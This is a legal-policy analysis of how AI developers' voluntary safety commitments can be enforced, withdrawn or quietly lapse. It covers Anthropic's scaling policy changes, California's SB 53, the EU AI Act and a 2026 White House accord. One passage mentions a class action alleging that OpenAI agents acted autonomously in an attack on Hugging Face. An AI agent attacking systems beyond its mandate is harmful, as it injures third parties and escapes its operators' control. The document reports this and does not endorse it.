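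Public shareholders cannot easily replace the directors either. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The trust could remove those directors, without going to court, for breaking a safety commitment. Mowshowitz doubted that this was much of a safeguard, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

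A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. A shareholder could check those reports against the safety framework for gaps. Chakravorti complained that Anthropic's reports had so far described effort rather than results, which would make them less useful as evidence. Delaware's courts appear to have said very little about how the balancing duty works in practice, so the first shareholder to sue over a safety commitment would have few precedents.

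## What happens when a commitment is withdrawn or quietly lapses?

An AI company can publicly withdraw a safety commitment, let it lapse without saying so, or stop keeping it while claiming to comply. A false claim of compliance is the easiest of these to challenge because it misstates a present fact, while an open withdrawal is the hardest because anyone who reads the announcement knows what to expect.

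It is not always obvious whether a company has withdrawn a commitment or let it lapse. A deleted web page can look like a withdrawal even though the company's policy has not changed, and a missing report may only be late.

### The list that disappeared from Anthropic's website

In early March 2025, The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website. The deleted material included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Separate commitments on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix, and that it continued to follow the White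 House commitments.

Archived copies of the page are consistent with his account. Anthropic listed the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments in a version dated November 19, 2024. They are in the same place in the version dated August 28, 2025, so the company had restored them by then. The copies do not show exactly when the commitments were missing. The older copy mentions Anthropic's Economic Index, which launched in February 2025, so some of its text must be newer than its date.

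Deleting the list did not break the commitments, because the White House text covers testing models and reporting on them, not displaying the commitments on a website. Restoring the list likewise does not prove that Anthropic did the testing. Clark's reply has more legal weight than the page because he made a claim about what the company was doing at the time. If Anthropic had stopped following the commitments, a regulator could have treated that claim as deceptive.

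The two copies also differ in a less noticed way. The older one said that models past Anthropic's capability thresholds, if stored under its current safeguards, "would present intolerable levels of risk". The later one said only that the thresholds correspond to different levels of required protection. The change may be innocent, since Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 and the old sentence was out of date. But the Seoul commitments also define thresholds by intolerable risk, so the older wording would have been more useful to someone trying to hold Anthropic to those commitments.

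### Anthropic's pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment that closely resembled the test promise. It had described its safety framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic said that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them alone.

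Anthropic said it had not yet faced this situation, which would mean it withdrew the commitment before it had an occasion to break it.

The old pause commitment was also weaker than it looked, because it had an escape clause. Williams and Freund traced the clause through earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anyone suing over the commitment in 2025 would have had to deal with that clause.

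But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding. The FTC could have treated the footnote as fine print. A claim about earlier years is still possible after Anthropic withdrew the promise in 2026, although the FTC would have to show that the impression mattered to customers.

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it admits that it will often know too little.

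Reactions to the change differed. The newsletter article *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but they came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one that Anthropic would probably not have followed. They noted that the change had not lowered any existing safeguard.

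Anthropic still cited the Seoul commitments beside its safety framework in July 2026, after giving up its commitment to an unconditional pause. A critic could argue that a company that has done this cannot claim to follow Paragraph IV, the Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did. That is a reasonable defense of revising the framework, but it is less clear that it also justifies dropping the promise the framework was supposed to carry out.

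Anthropic made an earlier, less conspicuous change on March 31, 2025, when it dropped a promise from its first framework to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It said the promise added unnecessary complexity. Critics noticed in May, when the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's page on the framework's history had not highlighted the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. The change counts as a withdrawal, but only readers who compared the documents closely would have known about it.

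### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card (a summary of the model's abilities, limits and safety tests) until mid-April. Members of the UK Parliament later called this delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

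The White House commitments fit the case better than the Seoul ones because Google had promised to report on every significant public release in scope, and a release labelled experimental is still public. But that promise, like the Seoul commitments on transparency, sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, so a critic could show at most that Google published later than people expected.

xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would issue a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed on May 10 without a new version, and that the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI did not acknowledge the missed date on its official channels. It published the finished framework on August 20.

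xAI's lapse was temporary, and it would be hard to find anyone who lost money because of it. xAI could also argue that its draft met the Seoul deadline, since the companies had promised to publish a framework, not a finished one. That argument would be weak if the draft did not cover any model xAI was building. When xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, critics could not cite the White House promise to report on new models, because xAI had never made that promise.

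### Have the White House commitments ended?

The companies said they "intend" the White House commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. A company might argue that such regulations are already in force, or that the commitments ended with the administration that announced them.

The change of president did not end the commitments. The companies, not the government, made them, and the text does not mention President Biden's term. People of Color in Tech reported that several companies confirmed after Donald Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. Clark's reply came six weeks after the inauguration.

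President Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order on AI, on his first day in office, did not end the White House voluntary commitments either, because they came before the order and did not depend on it. A company could argue instead that the order was the regulation that ended them. The order did impose reporting requirements, and the White House had said in July 2023 that it would pursue both executive action and legislation. But Apple made the commitments in July 2024, while the order was in force, which would have been pointless if the order had already replaced them.

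State laws support a better argument that the commitments have ended. The text refers to "regulations" without limiting them to federal ones, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. But the eight commitments also cover rewards for people who report flaws, research on bias, and the use of AI against climate change, among other subjects that SB 53 does not regulate. A company could argue that SB 53 has replaced only the commitments it overlaps with. The wording allows that reading, but it refers to the commitments as a group, so it is at least as natural to read it as continuing all of them until the law covers most of them.

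The word "intend" limits this argument's usefulness because it leaves a company free to change its mind. A new law also does not cancel a promise that a company keeps repeating. The commitments therefore probably remain in effect for any signatory that has not withdrawn, and none appears to have done so formally. A company that thinks the commitments have expired would be safer saying so than silently relying on the clause.

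### Changing a promise after people have acted on it

The main US precedent on changed promises involves Gateway Learning, which sold reading and math products under the name "Hooked on Phonics". Its website promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age ranges and gender of their children. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed this, did nothing to draw attention to the change, and continued to rent out information it had collected under the old policy.

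The complaint, FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), made three charges:

- Gateway deceived customers by renting out their information after promising not to.
- It acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information it already held.
- It deceived customers again by not telling them about the change, because the old policy had promised that it would.

The FTC described its case against Gateway as its first about a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned and get customers' express consent before sharing any information collected under the old policy.

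In February 2024, FTC staff repeated the point for AI companies, warning that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning concerned user data and did not mention safety commitments.

The older archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page said it did not train its models on users' conversations by default. In August 2025, Anthropic announced it would start training on consumer conversations unless users opted out. It asked existing users to choose, and applied the change only to new chats and old ones that users resumed. Those steps addressed the main problems in the *Gateway* case, which were the lack of notice and applying new rules to old data.

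The charge about old data is hard to apply to the test promise. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and couldn't take it back, so the new policy made a completed exchange worse for them. When an AI company trains a more dangerous model, it doesn't change how it treats anything its customers have already handed over, and they can cancel if it announces the policy change first. The remedy doesn't fit either, because a company can ask each customer for permission to share that customer's data but can't sensibly ask millions of people for separate permission to train one model.

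Customers who have paid a year in advance more closely resemble Gateway's customers, particularly if the company used its safety promise to sell the subscription. So do businesses that have built products on one developer's model and would find it expensive to switch. The FTC might argue that they should be able to leave with a refund, but refunds would not stop the company from training the model.

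The charge of failing to give notice applies much better. Many safety frameworks include a promise to announce changes, and the Seoul companies promised to explain their changes publicly. Anthropic's framework commits the company to publishing each new version, with a record of the differences, by the date the version takes effect. A company that secretly weakens its framework therefore breaks two promises, and the promise to give notice is far easier to check.

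### Must a company update what it told investors?

US securities law does not generally require a company to announce bad news as soon as it learns of it. In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (available on Justia), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that companies may keep silent unless a specific law creates a duty to disclose.

Developers may have to correct a statement that was wrong from the start. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (OpenJurist), the court explained that this duty applies when a company makes a statement it believes to be true, then learns that it was false when made. Suppose a developer tells investors that a model is below its threshold, then discovers that the evaluation was faulty and the model was already above it. The developer would have to correct the statement within a reasonable time.

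When a commitment lapses, the company's original statement was true but its conduct later changed, and courts disagree about whether the company must update the statement. According to Venable's *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information*, the Seventh Circuit recognizes no such duty, but other courts have accepted one in some circumstances. Courts that accept the duty usually limit it to statements about the future. In a 2017 case against American Express, a federal judge in New York held that a company need not update statements of existing fact that are neither hype nor projections (Securities Law Alert's *Companies Have No Duty to Update Statements of Existing Fact* (2017)).

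A lapsed promise to run tests puts investors in an awkward position. If the promise describes what the company currently does, the company may not have to update it. If it is a statement about the future, some courts might require an update, but the protection Congress gave forward-looking statements may cover the company.

Calling a statement a "commitment" may not make it easier to enforce. When the medical company Baxter used that word for its financial targets, the Seventh Circuit (2004) found the word choice strange, because a company cannot force its customers to buy more. The court accepted the parties' view that the targets were forward-looking statements. An AI company controls whether it trains a model, so a judge could reasonably treat its commitment as more than a forecast, though no court appears to have decided this.

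### The test promise in all three situations

Suppose a company trains a model past its threshold without the promised safeguards. In the first column of the table, it announces before training that it has withdrawn the test promise. In the second, it leaves the promise on its website and makes no new statement. In the third, it tells customers and investors after the training run that it has kept the promise.

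| Legal route | Announced withdrawal | Silent lapse | False claim of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Fails for the public, who have no contract. A customer who wrote the promise into its own contract can still sue, because one side cannot cancel a term alone. | Same result, but the customer may need audit rights to discover the breach. | Same result, and a customer who signed or renewed because of the claim may also sue for misrepresentation. |
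| Promissory estoppel | Weak. It can only protect people who relied on the promise before the announcement, such as a researcher who had changed jobs. | Slightly better, because people may go on relying on the promise. | Better still, because a fresh assurance makes it more reasonable to rely on the company. |
| Negligence | No claim without an injury. After one, the old promise is evidence that the company knew of the precaution. | Same, and internal records may show that the company knowingly dropped the precaution. | Same, and a victim may be able to show that others relaxed their own precautions because of the claim. |
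| FTC | Weak, because a clear announcement leaves no false impression. Customers who paid in advance are a possible exception. | Plausible, because the old page misleads new readers. The FTC must show that it matters to them. | Strong, because the company has made an express false statement about its conduct. |
| State consumer law | Weak, for the same reason. | Plausible, and many states can seek penalties for a first violation. | Strong, and customers who paid because of the claim may be able to sue too. |
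| EU and UK consumer law | Weak, if the company also stops advertising that it follows the code. | Possible, if it still tells consumers that it is bound by a code with a firm, verifiable commitment. | Stronger, because false information about a company's commitments can itself be misleading. It must still be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. |
| Securities law | Weak, because investors know about the change before they trade. | Weak if the company is silent, since the duty to update is disputed. Stronger if it praises its framework and leaves out the breach. | Strong if the claim was knowingly false and the share price falls when the truth comes out. |
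| Shareholder suit against directors of a public benefit corporation | Weak if the board weighed the interests involved and recorded its reasons. | Stronger if the board never considered the safeguards. | Stronger if the directors knew that the claim was false. |

A well-advised company would announce its withdrawal before it started training. Quietly deleting the promise is a poor substitute, because people who had read it earlier would not know the company had withdrawn it.

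Most of these laws give companies a reason to be honest about breaking a promise but little reason to keep it. Customers, employees and governments also put some pressure on companies to keep their promises, but that pressure weakens if several companies withdraw similar promises together. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports Anthropic introduced.

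### Who would know about a lapse?

If a company breaks the test promise with an unreleased model, the first people to know will usually be its own staff.

Anthropic's framework requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted version with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share that version with at least 200 employees, a change it made so that it could restrict some highly sensitive material as the company grows. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the official in charge of the framework. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

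These arrangements make a complete cover-up difficult, but they do not guarantee that the public finds out. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell its board but "may" tell the public. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards work. A risk report must get a full outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information.

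The risk reports cover an unreleased model only once Anthropic is using it internally and has decided that it could pose significantly greater risks than models it has already reported on. They don't cover a model still in training. Because the test promise forbids the training itself, Anthropic could break that promise months before it had to write a report.

Outside testers may not detect a lapse. Anthropic says it works with METR and with government institutes in the United States and Britain, but this testing is voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide a lapse could choose not to invite the testers.

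Even employees may not know that a model has crossed a threshold, because the company decides which evaluations to run and how to interpret the results. If it never runs the evaluation that would reveal the crossing, there may be no document for a regulator to subpoena. The regulator would then have to base its case on the company's failure to run that evaluation.

### When a government relies on a company's threshold

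Suppose a government decides to begin emergency inspections as soon as a leading developer declares that its AI has passed the developer's own threshold for automated AI research. The government then doesn't have to define the threshold, but the company can decide when the inspections begin.

Anthropic has changed this threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the lower being a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 it replaced both levels with a single threshold, a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. It revised the definition again in April and July. The July version is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled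 in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further. A model that could replace only entry-level researchers would have triggered the inspections in 2025 but might not in late 2026.

Anthropic's example shows how demanding the test of doubled speed is. If computing power and better algorithms each normally make AI development three times more effective in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that speed would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

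Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas, and the yearly gain would have dropped from ninefold to threefold without AI's help, but AI does enough of the research to keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But it is no faster than before, and Anthropic said in July that it would not count this as passing the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may continue at the same pace. The definition is sensible for that purpose, but it would give no warning to a government worried about how much research AI already does.

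Tying emergency inspections to the threshold could also make the company less willing to declare that it has passed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its framework partly because a declaration could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to make one.

A government that wants a dependable trigger should define it in its own rules, so that a company cannot change the definition by revising its framework. It should also require companies to regularly report the underlying measurements, such as the share of research work done by AI and how fast their models are improving, whether or not they think they have passed a threshold.

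## Which laws and agreements make a published commitment binding?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, lets each AI developer choose its own thresholds but allows the state to penalize a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it publishes. The state does not have to prove that a contract existed, that anyone lost money, or that customers cared about the promise, all of which can be obstacles under older laws.

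### How SB 53 works

California's *SB 53* covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must write a safety framework, put it into practice, and publish it conspicuously on their websites.

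The framework must explain what safeguards the company applies and how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

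A large developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident, usually within 15 days
- fails to comply with its own framework

The last item makes SB 53 the best law so far for enforcing the test promise. If a company put the promise in its framework and then trained the model without the safeguards, it would break the law even if it had been sincere and nobody was hurt.

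Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The statute does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months is one violation or many. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The same amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Companies now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model without customers or investors finding out.

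SB 53 does not require a framework to contain anything like the test promise. It also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer could apparently drop the test promise, start training the next day and tell the public three weeks later. In the meantime, it could not falsely claim to be following the old version.

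No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early allegation that a company had broken the law. The allegation depended on whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for every high-risk model, or only for those that could also work autonomously for long periods. When a framework is ambiguous, it is hard to tell whether a developer has met its statutory duty to follow it.

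Private plaintiffs have begun to cite SB 53 too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The suit cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself on the ground that its agents acted autonomously, but the violation it alleges is of a California computer-crime law. It is unclear whether a customer who lost money could use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition claim.

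### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | In force | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Penalties for breaking the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Registration with the state, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | A duty to reduce severe risks, whatever the company has promised |

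New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and largely follows California's approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so New York also leaves the decision to stop a release largely to the company.

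Illinois is the first state to require regular outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could help uncover secret lapses, because they take place every year whether or not anyone has reported a breach. But the first audits are more than a year away, and their value will depend on whether auditors can see training records and on who reads their reports.

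The EU's law is stricter because its basic duties apply whatever a company has promised. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

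Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter is very close to the Seoul commitments. Signatories must write a framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. Most of the leading Western developers signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

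The code is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically illegal. But a signatory that ignored it would have to prove in another way that it was meeting its legal duties, and the Commission must take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, if the Commission is considering action over a systemic risk and the company offers to take specific precautions, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Few other mechanisms anywhere turn an AI company's voluntary safety promise directly into an obligation. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet, or to have fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

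### What the new laws leave voluntary

None of these laws adopts the text of the White House or Seoul commitments. California may now require a company that published no framework after Seoul to publish one, but only because the company meets the state's size and computing thresholds. SB 53 also does not make every safety policy a company has published legally binding.

Anthropic, for example, uses the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document, which Anthropic describes as "our voluntary safety policy" and which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

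According to Anthropic's summary, its SB 53 compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The summary lists automated AI research only among the thresholds in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic promised only in that policy not to cross the automated research threshold without certain safeguards, it could argue that breaking the promise did not violate SB 53.

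California could reply that the voluntary policy is a framework under SB 53, because the law defines a framework by its function, as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A court might still let a company choose which document is its official framework, particularly if the company labels both documents clearly. California would have a stronger reply in the law's ban on false statements, which covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. A company that lied about following its voluntary policy could therefore be liable even if it was free to abandon the policy.

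There is a reasonable case for having two documents. A company that risks a penalty for missing any of its goals will probably set easier ones, and a separate policy lets it experiment with stricter safeguards. But customers who read the more ambitious document may not realize that it is harder to enforce.

### Binding a company by agreement

A regulator can also get a company to accept a commitment in a settlement. If a court approves the settlement as a consent decree, its terms can go further than what the court could have ordered after a trial, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). A developer accused of deceiving customers could therefore agree to stop training at a set threshold, even though a court might only have ordered it to correct its website. Regulators need a plausible case to have this leverage.

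The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a different kind of leverage over OpenAI because they supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted to restructure its business without a legal fight over its nonprofit's assets. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, subject to a list of conditions, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

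Under these arrangements, OpenAI's nonprofit can still appoint and remove the directors of the business. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also tell Delaware before significantly changing its governance.

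These promises are much stronger than the 2023 ones. OpenAI made them to named officials and got something it wanted in return, so they are harder to dismiss as unenforceable gifts. But they mostly specify who has the power to stop a model, without specifying when that power must be used. If the committee approved a reckless release after a proper discussion, OpenAI might not breach any of the terms. Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce them, and members of the public probably can't.

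Governments can also write safety terms into their contracts to buy AI. A July 2025 executive order from the Trump administration told agencies to require that the language models they buy follow principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to charge the supplier for decommissioning any model that does not. Agencies could require safety tests in the same way.

If a supplier lies about meeting such a term, it may be liable under the False Claims Act. The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's lawsuit alleging that it had misrepresented how well it met the cybersecurity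 requirements in its federal contracts.

The most promising part for AI safety is that employees can bring a case themselves. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers, so an engineer who knew that a promised evaluation had never happened could sue without first persuading an agency to act.

But the false statement must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if the government kept paying after it learned the truth, that is strong evidence against the claim. A press release about responsible AI would not be enough. An agency that wanted this protection should make compliance an express condition of payment and require the company to certify it with each invoice. Even then, the company could argue that the agency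 lost little because the model it bought worked well.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest voluntary commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and six executives signed the two-page document on September 29, 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. xAI did not make the 2023 commitments, so the accord is a new, though voluntary, commitment for it.

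*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies are also supposed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

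The accord had no dates at first. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
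| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor announces it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Hardly, and a company that missed the date could say it had tried |

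The accord is no easier to enforce as a contract than the 2023 commitments. The signatures make it harder for a company to deny agreeing, but the government does not appear to have given anything in exchange. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which a company's lawyers would quote as evidence that nobody meant it to be legally binding. The text also says that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which implies that they aren't law yet. Duball noted that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

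The accord is somewhat more useful under consumer-protection and securities law. A developer's statement that it has hired an external auditor is either true or false, and customers and investors will want to know which after December 31. The FTC should know the dates, since its chairman helps to lead the task force that agreed to them. Audit reports would also give regulators evidence that they rarely had for the 2023 commitments.

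Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments described in these accounts also don't set a capability threshold or require a company to hold back a model that fails an audit, so they don't cover the test promise. An audit under the accord could produce good evidence that a developer's safeguards don't work, and the developer still wouldn't be obliged to stop.

The administration may be content with that. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. Enforcement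 has improved only slightly since 2023, almost entirely because of the dates and the auditors.

### A clause that someone could enforce

In the first White House commitment of 2023, companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" but left the details of the external testing open. If a state were buying AI services, it could put a stricter version in the contract:

> This clause applies to every model that the Developer trains with more than 10^26 operations and releases on or after March 1, 2027. At least 45 days before release, the Developer will give the Evaluator named in Schedule A access to the version it intends to release. The Evaluator will spend at least 20 working days running the tests in Schedule A, which cover help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It will then send the State of California a signed statement of the tests it completed and their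 results. The Developer will not release the model until the State has received that statement. The Developer may withdraw from this clause by giving the State and the public 180 days' written notice, but the clause will still apply to any model that the Developer began training before the notice period ended. The State may sue to enforce this clause and may ask a court to block a release that would violate it.

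The state's payments under the contract supply the consideration that the 2023 commitments lacked. A judge could also enforce the clause without supervising AI research or deciding whether a model is safe, because the judge would only need to determine whether the state had received the statement. The notice period stops a company from withdrawing the week before a test it wants to avoid.

The clause guarantees testing, but the developer could still release a model that did badly. To prevent that, the schedule would have to set a failing score, which the two sides would probably argue about for months. The state might also decide not to sue, so it could insist on naming a second party, such as a nonprofit, with its own right to enforce the clause.

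Adapting the clause to the test promise would mean moving the tests into the training run. The evaluator could measure the model's ability to automate AI research each time the computing power used in training doubled, and the developer would have to pause if the score passed the threshold before the safeguards were ready. A developer would resist giving an outsider that much access to an unfinished model. A single state's business is probably not worth enough to change its mind, but a large federal contract might be.
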